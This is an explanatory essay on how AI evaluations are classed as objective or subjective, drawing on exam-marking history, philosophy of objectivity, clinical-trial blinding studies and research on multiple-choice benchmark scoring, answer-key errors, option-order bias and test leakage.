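# Objective and subjective evaluation of AI systems, and whether alignment to human values can be measured objectively

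## How AI evaluations are sorted into objective and subjective

An evaluation of an AI system is a procedure for scoring or judging what the system does. Developers run evaluations to compare one version of a model with the next, and outside researchers run them to look for faults. Many evaluations use a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring method, so that different systems can be compared. Researchers commonly sort evaluations into objective and subjective ones. Objective evaluations include multiple-choice questions, tasks with a goal that a program can check, and rules that the output must follow. Subjective evaluations rely on ratings by people or by language models standing in for people.

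The labels "objective" and "subjective" matter most for value alignment, the degree to which a system acts according to the values of a stated person, group or document. Few people doubt that a program can count correct answers to arithmetic problems, but it is much less clear whether a program could count good conduct in the same way. The answer depends partly on what "objective" means.

### One answer, four scores

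Suppose a user asks an AI travel assistant to book tomorrow's earliest train from Paris to Lyon and to report the departure time in one sentence. The assistant replies that it has booked the 6:00 and wishes the user a pleasant journey.

One tester compares the time in the reply with an answer key, a stored set of correct answers (many papers call them "gold answers"). The key has 6:00, so the reply is correct. Another tester ignores the wording, finds a ticket in the railway's booking system, and records that the assistant reached the goal. A short program counts one sentence in the reply and records that the reply obeyed the rule. A person reads the reply and gives it four out of five for helpfulness.

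Only the person had to use judgement, but all four scores can mislead. If the railway moved the train to 5:50 last week, the answer key no longer matches the ground truth, which is the fact a measurement should agree with whether or not anyone has recorded it correctly. The ticket may exist but be first class, at four times the price. The testers want to know whether the assistant is helpful. Helpfulness is the construct, the property the test is supposed to measure. Nobody can measure it directly, so each tester relies on a proxy, something easy to score that stands in for it. The person's rating is a proxy too, unless that person is the one taking the train.

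Reliability is how closely repeated measurements of the same thing agree, and validity is how well a test measures the construct it is meant to measure. The sentence counter is perfectly reliable because it always gives the same reply the same result, but it is a poor measure of helpfulness because a one-sentence refusal would pass. The human rater is less reliable, since they might score the same reply differently on another day, and a colleague might give it a different score. But a rater who looked at the booking would notice the fare, which matters to helpfulness and isn't reflected in a sentence count.

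Reliability also limits validity. In classical test theory, if two raters' errors are independent and their scores correlate at *r*, a single rater's score can correlate with the construct at no more than √*r*. If the raters' scores correlate at 0.49, for example, the limit is 0.7, however sensible their criteria. High reliability does not guarantee high validity, as the sentence counter shows.

### Three published classifications

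*A Survey on Large Language Model based Autonomous Agents* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025, first released in 2023) covers systems in which a language model plans and acts over many steps. In subjective evaluation, as they define it, human annotators score or rank an agent's outputs, or try to tell them from a human's, as in the Turing test. They recommend this where no dataset exists or where a quantitative metric is hard to design, as with user-friendliness. Objective evaluation uses quantitative metrics that researchers can compute, compare and track over time. Of the 29 systems and benchmarks they tabulate, 27 have an objective evaluation and six have a subjective one, including four that have both.

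Wang and colleagues' list of objective metrics includes task success, cost and similarity to humans. The last group covers coherence, fluency and "human acceptance rate", but an acceptance rate is a count of human verdicts. If counting verdicts makes them objective, then so does averaging them, and the annotators' scores on the subjective side become objective as soon as someone computes their mean. Wang and colleagues also want ideal metrics to match how people feel when they use the agent in real life. This is reasonable, but it makes human opinion the standard for both objective and subjective evaluation.

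Mou, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *From Individual to Society*, review the use of language models to simulate people and societies. When a model imitates one individual, they count as subjective any assessment that people or language models make against subjective standards, such as interviewing the simulated character and rating its tone. Objective assessment is mathematical, using accuracy for multiple-choice questions and rankings, and overlap with a reference text for written answers. They consider it more credible but "highly restricted" in scope. They put games and task completion in a separate class, "interactive evaluation". For groups of agents working together, they instead sort evaluations by who or what does the scoring (automatic, model or human), and human-likeness appears under both automatic and model scoring. For whole simulated societies, they class as objective the evaluations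 that compare the simulation with real-world data.

The third classification, in *OpenCompass* (OpenCompass Team, 2026), is based on the type of task. It comes from a team at Shanghai AI Laboratory that maintains a platform for running more than 100 test datasets. Objective evaluation is for tasks with definitive gold answers, such as multiple-choice questions, mathematics and code generation. Subjective evaluation is for open-ended tasks with no unique gold answer, such as creative writing. For these tasks, a model judge (a language model that scores or compares other models' outputs) typically rates qualities like coherence and usability. Wang and colleagues call an evaluation subjective when a human does the judging, but this classification doesn't depend on who judges. A model judge may also mark an objective task if the answers are too complicated to check with a rule.

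The three classifications agree about multiple-choice questions and disagree about a good deal else:

| What the evaluation uses | Wang and colleagues | Mou and colleagues | *OpenCompass* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match with a stored answer | Objective | Objective | Objective |
| Fluency | Objective | No fixed place | Subjective |
| Completion of a task by an agent | Objective | Interactive, for simulated individuals | No separate class |
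| Questionnaire that the model fills in | Subjective, in the case of EmotionBench | Objective | No separate class |
| Verdict of a model judge | Stand-in for human judgement | Subjective, for simulated individuals | Mostly subjective |

EmotionBench, in the questionnaire row, is a benchmark that describes upsetting situations to a model and then has it fill in self-report scales of the kind psychologists give to people. Wang and colleagues classify it under human annotation, presumably because of its subject. Mou and colleagues group questionnaires alongside multiple-choice questions because of how researchers score them.

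A definition of objective evaluation that depends on gold answers leaves out tasks that have no unique correct answer but that a computer can check without anybody's opinion, such as writing a program to sort a list or replying about a train in one sentence. *OpenCompass* classifies responses to complex instructions as subjective, but the platform also supports IFEval, a benchmark of instructions that simple programs can verify.

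In practice, the subjective label is applied even more loosely. The platform's user guide, OpenCompass' *Subjective Evaluation Guidance*, gives human preference as the key criterion and offers two sample questions. One asks for a polite email to a supervisor about a meeting, which fits that criterion. The other asks which way a ball first travels when thrown vertically into the air, and has the reference answer "up". A multi-turn example uses a riddle about overtaking the runner in second place, which also has one right answer. A model judge scores all of these items, and that seems to be why they are labelled subjective.

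Other sources add a third class for cases that don't fit easily into either category. *Towards Pervasive Distributed Agentic Generative AI* (Molinari and Ciravegna, 2025) classes human ratings as subjective and quantitative metrics as objective, and lists evaluation by language models separately. In *Evaluation*, part of the documentation for AutoAlign, a toolkit for aligning language models, the third class is safety. Objective evaluation there compares responses with standard answers by rule, and subjective evaluation takes human preference as its gold standard. Safety evaluation, the part of the toolkit that comes closest to testing a model's values, covers toxic output and whether the model refuses requests reasonably.

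### Where the words come from

The words "objective" and "subjective" were used of school examinations long before they were used of AI evaluations. In 1912 Daniel Starch and Edward Elliott published a study in which teachers at many American high schools marked the same two English papers, and in 1913 they published another on geometry. Monroe and Souders (1923), in *The Present Status of Written Examinations and Suggestions for Their Improvement*, report that in the geometry study 116 teachers gave one paper marks ranging from 28 to 92 out of 100. They called such marking "highly subjective", by which they meant that different teachers tend to assign different marks to the same paper. In this sense, marking is subjective when it is unreliable, even if the question has a right answer, as geometry questions generally do.

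Starch then looked for the causes, and the textbook *Educational Psychology* reports the results. Ten instructors in a single department marked ten English papers, and the marks for one paper ranged from 20 to 68. On average, a mark differed from its paper's mean by 5.3 points, compared with 5.4 among teachers at different schools, so differences between schools accounted for only 0.1 of a point. Correcting for each instructor's general severity or leniency removed another 1.0 point. Starch also had teachers re-mark papers they had already marked, without knowing their earlier marks, and from the shifts attributed 1.75 points to the difficulty of telling neighbouring levels of quality apart. The remaining 2.55 points, the largest share, came from teachers who gave different credit for the same merit or deducted different amounts for the same error. Because these teachers disagreed about what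 should count, more careful reading would not have removed this part of the variation.

A British inquiry found much the same two decades later. The Press Association's *Element of Change* reported in December 1935 that 14 experienced examiners had re-marked 15 school-certificate scripts, all originally given the same moderate mark. The examiners gave them more than 40 different marks. When they marked the scripts again 12 to 19 months later, they changed their verdict of pass, fail or credit in 92 of 210 cases.

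The reformers responded by changing the questions. Clarke and colleagues date the multiple-choice format to 1914 and its spread in achievement tests to the 1920s onward. In 1923 Monroe and Souders described a "new examination" of true-false statements, lists from which the pupil picks an answer, and sentences with a missing word. It appealed because the teacher would have "little or no occasion to use judgment" in scoring. The missing-word items were still less objective than the others, since someone had to decide whether a near-synonym deserved credit.

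Monroe and Souders did not think the new format should replace the old. They considered it of limited use in mathematics and of no use in English composition, and thought it missed what pupils show when asked to explain, compare or discuss. In later terms, the new format was more reliable but measured a narrower construct. They also pointed out that nobody had a perfectly accurate measure of school achievement to compare either kind of examination against, so the dispute could only be about which was less inaccurate.

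Telephone engineers also distinguish objective from subjective evaluation, but they give priority to the subjective kind. In 1996 the International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency for telecommunications standards, set out listening tests in *Methods for Subjective Determination of Transmission Quality*. People hear recorded speech and rate it from 1 (bad) to 5 (excellent), and the average is called the mean opinion score. Panels of listeners are slow and expensive, so in 2001 the Union standardised PESQ, a program whose full title includes the phrase "objective method". PESQ compares the original recording with the version that came through the network, using a model of human hearing, and predicts the score that listeners would give. Engineers validate such programs by checking how closely the predictions correlate with real listeners' scores.

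School reformers, then, saw human judgement as a source of error and objective tests as a way to remove it. Telephone engineers want to know how people judge a call, and they use objective scores as a cheap way to estimate that. Whether or not AI researchers took their vocabulary from either field, both attitudes appear in their classifications. Wang and colleagues, in their survey, want metrics that match users' feelings, as a telephone engineer would. *OpenCompass* relies on definitive answers, which is closer to the school reformers' approach.

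The criterion examiners use classifies the disputed cases most easily, provided it is applied only to the scoring. Scoring is objective when a fixed procedure, such as an answer key, a program or a rule, leaves the scorer nothing to judge, and subjective when it depends on the judgement of a person or of a model standing in for one. A human acceptance rate is therefore subjective, however precisely it is calculated. A questionnaire that a model fills in and a script adds up is objective, even if the questions are about sadness. Fluency can be either, depending on whether a formula or a reader produces the score. People sometimes also call a test objective because its answer key is correct, or because what it measures is not a matter of opinion, but the criterion does not cover these questions.

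## What can be objective: the marking, the answer key or the thing measured

A quiz about painters might have two items. In one, pupils pick the year of Rembrandt's birth from a list. In the other, they pick the better painter, Rembrandt or Rubens, and the correct answer in the key is Rembrandt. A program can mark both items without judging anything, so both count as objective evaluation. But the first answer is in the key because Rembrandt was born in 1606, while the second is there because whoever wrote the quiz prefers his paintings.

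People who call a test objective can mean that marking it takes no judgement, that its answer key rests on fact rather than opinion, or that it measures something, such as temperature, that exists whatever anyone thinks or feels. A test can meet one of these conditions and fail another. For example, a script can add up the answers to a pain questionnaire without judgement, but pain exists only when someone feels it.

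### Facts about minds

In *Social Ontology*, the philosopher John Searle (2006) separates two distinctions that people make with the words "objective" and "subjective". The first is about statements. A statement is epistemically objective if people can establish whether it is true independently of anyone's attitudes, such as a statement of the year Rembrandt was born. It is epistemically subjective if it is a matter of opinion, such as the claim that Rembrandt was a better painter than Rubens. The second distinction is about how things exist. Mountains and molecules are ontologically objective because they exist regardless of what anyone feels. Pains, itches and thoughts are ontologically subjective because they exist only while a person or an animal experiences them.

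Something can be subjective in the ontological sense and still be a matter of fact. A toothache exists only for the person who feels it, but "Anna has a toothache" is true or false, and a dentist who denies it can be wrong.

Money depends on minds in a different way. A twenty-dollar bill is money because people treat it as money, not because of its physics or chemistry. Searle calls such facts observer-relative, and his rough test for them is whether the fact could have held if there had never been any conscious beings. Without conscious beings, there would have been no money, though gravity would still have pulled the moon towards the earth. A shopper can still be wrong about what a banknote is worth, for example by mistaking a twenty for a ten.

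Helpfulness is probably more like money than like a toothache, since a reply is helpful only in relation to what somebody wants. Searle holds a similar view of functions in general. He says even the heart has the function of pumping blood only because people value staying alive, though he acknowledges that many disagree.

Searle argues that "epistemic objectivity does not require ontological objectivity", and adds that if it did, there could be no social sciences. For value alignment, this means that a survey's findings about a population's values can be true or false even though those values exist only in people's minds. Whether people are right to hold those values depends on whether there are moral truths, which philosophers dispute.

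### Procedure, agreement and convergence

Searle's distinctions concern statements and things, but not how a tester arrives at a score. In *The Irreducible Complexity of Objectivity*, Heather Douglas (2004) lists eight senses of "objective" that people can check by examining how someone reached a result, and argues that none reduces to another. Some of these senses matter a good deal for measurement.

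A result has procedural objectivity if it comes out the same whoever carries out the procedure. Douglas's example is a multiple-choice test "once the key is made", but somebody has to make the key. A fixed procedure removes the marker's judgement, but not the values involved in choosing what to count and where to put the threshold. For example, a developer might fail any model that refuses more than 5% of harmless requests. A program can apply that rule, but a person had to decide how much unnecessary refusal is tolerable.

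Concordant objectivity means that competent observers agree when each judges separately. The teachers who disagreed so widely over one geometry paper did not have it. Douglas considers agreement more impressive when the observers had no rules to follow, since they had more ways to disagree. But observers can share an illusion or a set of values, and someone has to decide who counts as competent. If the observers also argue out their differences, Douglas calls the result interactively objective, and thinks that even values might be objective in this sense if a diverse group settled on them after debate, though they would still depend on human beings.

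Convergent objectivity comes from reaching the same result by different methods, as when a birdwatcher identifies a species from both its colouring and its song. Agreement is weaker evidence when the methods depend on each other. For example, a model judge and a panel of raters may prefer the same replies partly because the judge learned from those raters' verdicts.

Detached objectivity requires the person judging not to let wishes take the place of evidence. Douglas distinguishes this requirement from a ban on all values in scientific reasoning, and rejects the ban. A researcher may reasonably decide that one kind of error is worse than another, but may not ignore a result because it is unwelcome.

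None of Douglas's eight senses of objectivity requires a property to exist independently of human beings. Douglas leaves that idea out because nobody can check it. A full description of a test therefore has to answer Searle's question about the property as well as Douglas's questions about the procedure.

### Six cases

The table below applies the questions about marking, answer key and property to six evaluations. Unit tests are short programs that run a piece of code on chosen inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. A model's win rate is the share of head-to-head comparisons in which users voted for its reply over another model's. The last case comes from *SOTOPIA* (Zhou, Zhu et al., 2023), which had language models role-play characters with private goals and then had a model score how far each character achieved its goal.

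| Evaluation | Does marking take judgement? | What does the key rest on? | Does the property depend on attitudes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic item | No | Fact | No |
| Unit tests for a program | No | Fact, given a specification that someone chose | No for meeting the specification; yes for being useful |
| Survey item on abortion, scored by distance from the national average | No | Fact about people's opinions | Yes, the population's |
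| Moral dilemma keyed to a majority vote | No | The voters' opinion | Yes for agreement with the voters; disputed for moral correctness |
| Win rate from users' votes | Yes, the users' | No key | Yes, the users' |
| SOTOPIA goal completion, 0 to 10 | Yes, a model's | No key, only a stated goal and a scale | Depends on the goal |

Four of the six can be marked without judgement, and their subjects range from arithmetic to abortion. We can therefore infer very little about an evaluation's answer key or subject from the fact that its marking is objective.

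A program marks the abortion item and the moral dilemma in nearly the same way, and both answer keys record what people said, but the researcher claims different things for the scores. Suppose people in one country rate abortion from 1 (never justifiable) to 10 (always justifiable) and average 4.6. A model that answers 5 is 0.4 away, and the survey can support the claim that this answer is close to national opinion. Now suppose 500 people vote on a dilemma, 310 choose option A, and the researcher stores A as the correct answer. If the researcher describes a model's choice of A as "morally correct", the key supports that claim only with an opinion. If the researcher instead reported "agreement with the majority of these voters", the same key would rest on fact.

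The survey score still depends on someone's decision to compare the model with the country's average answer, which isn't visible in the marking. If half the country answered 1 and half answered 10, the average would be 5.5, and a model that answered 5 or 6 would score well with an answer that nobody in the country gave. Such a decision is one of the ways Douglas thinks values get into a procedure.

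Unit tests have a similar gap between the answer key and the claim. A test can check objectively whether a function returns the list in the specified order, but the customer may have wanted a different order.

A win rate, like a human acceptance rate, is a count of judgements. Counting judgements is a good way to find out what users prefer, because users are the best authorities on that. As Douglas points out, a viewer's feelings about a film are not wrong just because other viewers felt differently. But the reliance on judgements is a problem if a developer cites the win rate as evidence that a model's answers are true, since users can prefer a false answer.

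In SOTOPIA, whether a character has achieved its goal can be a matter of fact or of judgement, depending on the goal. Zhou and colleagues created 90 scenarios and 40 characters. Each character knows its own goal but not the other's, and the two have up to 20 turns to talk or act. GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, then scores each character on seven dimensions, including goal completion. In one scenario, a chair is on sale for $100, the buyer's goal is to pay $80 and the seller's is to get $90. A program could compare the final price with each target. In another, a character wants a romantic partner to stop texting during video calls. If the partner says "I'll try", the scorer has to decide how many points out of ten that deserves.

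To check GPT-4's scores, the researchers had crowd workers rate 200 of the conversations. The workers agreed with one another only moderately (0.503, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). GPT-4's scores correlated with the workers' average most strongly on goal completion, at 0.71 when models played the characters and 0.78 when people did. The correlation for keeping secrets was 0.22, possibly because the scores varied so little. Every model averaged between −0.14 and −0.07 on a scale from −10 to 0. When GPT-4 and the workers disagreed, GPT-4 more often gave the higher score.

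The 0.71 shows that GPT-4 can stand in for the workers fairly well on this dimension. The researchers did not compare its ratings with the goals actually achieved because they had no separate record of those, though they could have made one for a goal like the chair's price.

A later version of the system, *SOTOPIA-S4* (Zhou, Su and colleagues, 2025), includes a case with such a record. It simulates a job negotiation in which every possible salary and start date carries a fixed number of points. A salary of $120,000, for example, gives the candidate 6,000 points and the recruiter none. Adding up each side's points after they agree on terms takes no judgement, but whoever made the points table had to judge how much salary matters compared with the start date. For scenarios without such a table, the system still has a model score goal completion by default, and the researchers do not claim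 that this is better than human evaluation.

### Subjective outcomes in clinical trials

Medical researchers have labelled outcomes "subjective" and "objective" for decades, and have studied how consistently they use the labels and whether the difference affects results. In *Subjective and objective outcomes in randomized clinical trials*, Moustgaard, Bello and colleagues (2014) reviewed 90 methods publications that classify trial outcomes. They found three definitions of a subjective outcome: one that depends on the assessor's judgement, one that the patient reports, and a private phenomenon that only the patient can assess.

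The definitions pick out different things. Reading an X-ray takes judgement, but the patient does not report the result and other people can examine the bone. When a patient reports smoking ten cigarettes yesterday, a companion could have counted them. Pain is private and the patient reports it, but the nurse who writes down the patient's number need not judge anything. The definition about judgement concerns the marking, and the definition about private phenomena concerns the property. The definition about patient report concerns neither, only who supplies the information.

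The same researchers also looked at 200 trial reports published in 2012. Twelve described outcomes as subjective or objective, and none of the twelve defined the words.

Later reviews use "objective" and "subjective" in different ways. *The impact of blinding on trial results* (Pitre, Kirsh and colleagues, 2023) counts an outcome as subjective if patients report it or clinicians have to interpret it, and classes hospitalisation as objective. *Impact of blinding on estimated treatment effects in randomised clinical trials* (Moustgaard, Clayton and colleagues, 2020) puts readmission to hospital in a separate class because it depends on a clinician's decision.

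In their 2020 study, Moustgaard and colleagues tested whether the subjectivity of an outcome matters in practice. Trials often use blinding, which means hiding from patients, clinicians or assessors which treatment each patient received. If people's hopes influence their judgement of results, trials with unblinded assessors should report larger benefits, and the gap should grow as the outcome becomes more subjective. The study collected 142 meta-analyses, covering 1,153 trials, that each included both blinded and unblinded trials of the same kind of treatment. Two researchers who had not seen the trial results graded how much each outcome depended on the observer's judgement. Heart rate got the lowest grade, surgical wound infection the middle one, and a depression scale score the highest.

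The measure is a ratio of odds ratios. An odds ratio compares the odds of a bad outcome with and without the treatment, so a value below 1 favours the treatment. If unblinded trials give an odds ratio of 0.4 and blinded trials give 0.5, the ratio is 0.8, which means the unblinded trials made the treatment look better than the blinded ones did. A ratio of 1 means that blinding made no difference.

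For blinding of assessors, the average across 46 meta-analyses was 1.01, with a 95% credible interval from 0.86 to 1.18. By degree of subjectivity, the results were:

| Dependence on the observer's judgement | Ratio of odds ratios | 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.94 | 0.71 to 1.21 |
| Moderate | 1.05 | 0.83 to 1.38 |
| High | 1.10 | 0.75 to 1.63 |

The researchers had expected to confirm standard practice and were surprised by the result. Exaggeration would push the ratio below 1 for the most subjective outcomes, but the averages move, if anything, in the opposite direction. However, the intervals are wide enough to include substantial exaggeration at every level. The blinded and unblinded trials may also have differed in other ways that hid an effect.

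It is better to compare blinded and unblinded assessments of the same patients in the same trial. Few trials do this, but in earlier reviews of those that did, unblinded assessors of subjective outcomes exaggerated the odds ratio by 36% on average. Wang, Parpia and colleagues (2024), in *Compelling evidence from meta-epidemiological studies demonstrates overestimation of effects in randomized trials*, combined both kinds of evidence from 41 studies. They estimated a ratio of 0.69 (95% confidence interval 0.51 to 0.93) for subjective outcomes with unblinded assessors, and rated the evidence as high certainty. Pitre and colleagues found a smaller effect in comparisons within trials, with a ratio of 0.86 (0.81 to 0.92).

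The comparisons within trials deserve more weight, because the patients and the treatment are the same on both sides of each comparison. They make it likely that assessors' expectations affect their judgements, although the size of the effect is uncertain and the three grades of subjectivity did not predict it. The counterpart in AI is a rater who knows which reply came from the company's new model. Hiding the models' names takes little effort and protects detached objectivity while leaving the judgement to the rater.

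### Exact marking of contested concepts

AI researchers often have not even agreed on what they are measuring. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 language model benchmarks from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. They used keywords and a model to narrow down more than 46,000 papers, then had 29 experts read those that remained. For each benchmark, the experts recorded what its creators wanted to measure, what task they used, how they scored it and what they concluded.

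Most of the scoring was objective. Of the benchmarks, 81.3% used exact matching with a stored answer, and 40.7% used only that method. Model judges were used in 17.1% and human ratings in 13.0%.

The definitions were much less settled. Most of the benchmarks (78.2%) had a stated definition of what they measured, but the experts considered 47.8% of those definitions contested, so only about two benchmarks in five had a stated and widely accepted definition. Just over half of the benchmarks (53.4%) came with any evidence that they measured what they were supposed to.

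These figures depend on the experts' judgement, so the review is a subjective evaluation too. When a second expert went through 46 of the papers, agreement between the two experts was 0.524 after correction for chance, about the same as among the crowd workers who rated SOTOPIA. Because the review draws on conference papers, it also misses many benchmarks that companies build for themselves. Neither limitation seems large enough to overturn the contrast between exact scoring and unsettled definitions.

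Even in arithmetic, it can be unclear what a test measures. GSM8K is a set of grade-school word problems with numerical answers, so its marking is mechanical and its key rests on fact. Bean and colleagues judge it generally valid as a measure of performance on grade-school mathematics, but less clearly valid as a measure of logical reasoning, since the problems also require reading comprehension and calculation. Scores may also reflect memory, because a model that remembers an answer gets the same mark as one that works it out. Models score markedly lower on new problems of the same kind, probably because the original problems were in the training data.

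Whether a property's definition is contested is a separate question from whether the property depends on people's attitudes. People disagree about what reasoning is, but a model's ability to reason does not depend on anyone's attitudes. The definition of the share of users who prefer one reply to another is uncontroversial, even though that share depends entirely on users' attitudes.

Alignment benchmarks, which made up 8.1% of the sample, often have both problems. Bean and colleagues give "harmlessness" as an example of a contested concept. What counts as harm depends partly on what people value, and people also disagree about which harms the word should cover. If a developer chooses one definition and builds a measure around it, two readers can accept the score as accurate and still disagree about whether the model is harmless.

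## Choice questions and answer keys

Comparing an output with a stored answer is simplest when the question comes with a list of possible answers. The best-known test of this kind is MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), a set of about 16,000 four-option questions on 57 subjects. One question is how many ways there are to put four distinguishable balls into two indistinguishable boxes. The options are (A) 7, (B) 11, (C) 16 and (D) 8, and the answer key lists D. A model's score is the percentage of questions on which its choice matches the key, so guessing at random scores about 25%.

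A language model answers a multiple-choice question by producing text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, so testers have to decide what counts as its choice.

### From output to letter

One way is to read the model's probabilities. At each step, a model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The tester supplies the question, the options and the words "The correct answer is", then looks up the probabilities of "A", "B", "C" and "D". Suppose they are 0.10, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.25. The tester records D, although the other 0.60 of the probability is on other tokens. In a variant, the tester calculates the probability of each option's full text and records the most probable option.

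The other way is to let the model write a reply and extract a letter from it. Sebastian Raschka, who writes textbooks on building language models, illustrates this with a simple script that lets the model produce up to eight tokens and records the first A, B, C or D that appears, in upper or lower case. If the model replied "The answer is D", the script would record A, because of the first letter of "answer".

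Extractors used in practice are more careful. The one in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) looks for patterns such as "the answer is" followed by a letter, and then has a small language model read the reply and name the letter. Naming the letter usually takes very little judgement, but a reply that switches between two options would need some. Testers also have to decide how to score replies when extraction fails. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) counts a failure as a wrong answer, partly because following the requested format is a skill. After the researchers improved their extractor for Korean, it failed on less than 15% of replies for every model, but a failure rate of even a few per cent could change the order of models with similar scores.

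Lyu, Wu and Aji (2024), in *Beyond Probabilities*, scored the same models on the same questions by all three methods. These are some of the MMLU results, in per cent correct:

| Model | Written reply | Probability of the letter | Probability of the whole option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 52.8 | 38.5 | 59.7 |
| LLaMA-2-7B | 32.6 | 31.8 | 41.6 |
| LLaMA-2-70B-chat | 55.5 | 56.6 | 61.2 |

Mistral-7B's score varies by as much as 21 points depending on the method. Two methods can also produce similar scores from different answers. LLaMA-2-7B scored about 32% with both its written replies and its letter probabilities, but the two methods gave the same option on only 69% of the questions.

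*My Answer is C* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) examines why the letter a model rates most probable at the first token can differ from the answer it writes. A model trained for conversation may open with "Sure" or refuse to answer, and the letter probabilities then have little bearing on the rest of its reply. For Llama 2 7B Chat, the most probable letter differed from the written answer on 51.4% of MMLU questions. The model refused every question in the "moral scenarios" subject, so it failed that subject when testers read its replies, though its probabilities still yielded letters. The mismatch was only 13.2% for the 70B version. For the 7B model, it was larger on opinion surveys than on MMLU, and researchers also use such surveys to study models' values.

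These results come from old models, and current ones follow formatting instructions much better. Probability scoring now has a different problem because many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a probability taken at the first token ignores that reasoning. Extraction therefore makes more sense for these models.

### Guessing and wrong keys

Suppose a model takes a test of 100 four-option questions, reliably answers 60 correctly and picks at random on the other 40. Its expected score is 60 + 40 × ¼ = 70%. If the tester knows that the model guesses in this way, the formula (score − 25) / 75 recovers the 60%. Luck gives the score a standard deviation of about 2.7 points, so the same model could easily get 67% one day and 73% the next. Real guesses are also often better than random. If the model could rule out two wrong options on each of the 40 questions, its expected score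 would be 80%, and the formula would give 73% instead of 60%.

Suppose that five of the 100 keys are wrong, and that each wrong key names one of the three incorrect options. Suppose also that the errors are spread evenly over the questions the model knows and those it doesn't, and that the model always gives the true answer when it knows it. The model then gets credit for 57 of the 60 answers it knows. Its guesses still earn 10 points on average, because a random pick has a one-in-four chance of matching any key. The expected score falls to 67%. If the errors are not spread evenly, it could be anywhere from 65% (all five on questions the model knows) to 70% (all five on questions it guesses). A model that knows everything would get 95%, so wrong keys lower the best models' scores most.

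Five per cent is a realistic figure for faulty questions, though not all faults are wrong keys. For *Are We Done with MMLU?*, Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024) had 14 experts check 100 questions from each of MMLU's 57 subjects. The experts checked first whether the question and options were clear, then whether exactly one option was correct, and then whether the key named it. The researchers estimate that 6.49% of all MMLU questions have an error. Virology was the worst subject: 57% of its sampled questions had errors, and roughly a third had a wrong key. Ten leading models scored between 55% and 60% on the full virology sample, but between 86% and 93% on the questions without errors.

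In law and formal logic, some models did at least as well on the faulty questions as on the sound ones. Gema and colleagues suggest that the models may have memorised the faulty keys. That is possible, but many of the law questions are faulty because they don't specify which country's law applies, and a model that assumes American law can still reach the stored answer.

Models now score above 90% on MMLU, according to *A benchmark of expert level academic questions* (2026). At that level, faulty questions could account for most of the remaining errors, and a difference of a point or two between leading models is weak evidence of a difference in what they know. Better models can't fix faulty questions, and new tests still contain them. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) audited 251 groups of easy questions that most people had answered correctly and discarded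 115 because of ambiguity, wrong reference answers, grading problems or badly matched variants.

### Order and labels

If a model knows the answer, it shouldn't matter whether the answer is option A or option D. Ku (2026), in *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, tested this with 1,037 questions from the Law School Admission Test, the entrance exam for American law schools. Eight models answered the questions in their original form and again with the options shuffled. The six large models went from right to wrong, or the reverse, on 0.5% to 6.2% of the questions. GPT-5, for example, lost three correct answers and gained two. The two small models did so on 25% to 30%, but their gains and losses nearly cancelled out. The new order may not have caused most of those changes, since these two models gave the same answer five times in a row on fewer than half of the questions.

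Position matters much more when a model has to guess. In *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, Ovcharov (2026) used an exam for candidates to Ukraine's appeal courts. In one experiment, models saw the four options without the question, while Ovcharov moved the correct option through each position. Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose it 12% of the time when it came first and 65% of the time when it came last. GPT-5.6's accuracy varied by only 8.5 points across positions. Replacing the option letters with numbers or Cyrillic letters made almost no difference.

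Favoring one letter can raise a model's score if the correct answers are unevenly distributed. With the questions hidden, Llama 3.1 8B scored 29%, apparently better than chance, by answering A 92% of the time on a set in which A was correct for 29% of the questions. In the worked example, the ten points from guessing would also depend on the positions of the correct answers.

Testers often put a few solved questions before the real one, and the positions of the correct options in these examples can reveal the answer. Nowak, Cadet and Chin (2026), in *ABCD*, made 1,000 questions and their options out of random words, with a "correct" option chosen at random. They moved the correct option to the same position in the test question and in the five solved examples. No model should have beaten 25%, but some of the 13 open models exceeded 95% by following the pattern. When the researchers replaced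 the option letters with identical dashes and asked for the full text of the answer, several models fell close to 25%. On real tests, the same change cut the variation in scores between orderings to about a third of its original size.

### Leaked questions

Many test questions and their answer keys are on the internet, where developers collect training text, so models may have trained on them. This probably explains the drop in scores that Bean and colleagues described on new grade-school problems.

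Testers can look for leaks by comparing old questions with ones that no model could have seen. The training data for Ku's eight models was collected before the April 2025 law school test was released, but the 1,037 older questions were already available. GPT-5 scored 98.7% on the new test and 98.8% on the old questions, and each of the other large models also had scores within three points of each other on the two sets. This is only mildly reassuring, because the new test has just 77 questions and a model that can answer nearly all of them without having seen them has little to gain from memory.

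Ovcharov looked for leaks more directly, by hiding one wrong option and asking the model to reproduce it. A model might deduce the right answer from the law, but an examiner invented the wrong ones, so reproducing one nearly word for word suggests that the model has seen the question. Gemini 3.1 Pro did this for 8.6% of 406 questions and GPT-5.4 for 6.4%, so some of the exam had probably reached the training data. But the models were no better at picking the right option on these questions, and Ovcharov found no sign that exposure had raised the scores.

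### Answering without the question

The options can also give away the answer. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained a small model to pick the correct option without seeing the question, then tested it on items held back from training. It got 39% on MMLU, where chance is 25%, and 41% on MMLU-Pro, a harder version with ten options. On the two-option version of TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, it got 83%. Right and wrong options therefore differ in detectable ways, but ordinary models may not use the differences. Without this training, the same small model got only 23% on MMLU-Pro.

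Ovcharov's results suggest that strong models from 2026 can answer many multiple-choice questions from the options alone, without being trained to do so. Ovcharov first removed every question that Claude Haiku 4.5 could usually answer this way, which left 8,128 of the 11,990. Haiku then scored 20% on the rest with the questions hidden, slightly below chance. But GPT-5.6 scored 51.5% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 49.3%, so removing the questions one model could answer did not stop better models from scoring well above chance on the rest.

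Whether this is a fault depends on what the exam is meant to measure. One question asks what a child under 14 may do independently. The correct option is "minor everyday transactions", and a wrong one replaces "minor" with "various". Recognising the first phrase as the wording of the civil code demonstrates some legal knowledge, but it doesn't show that a model can apply the law to a question, which is what people usually take the score to mean.

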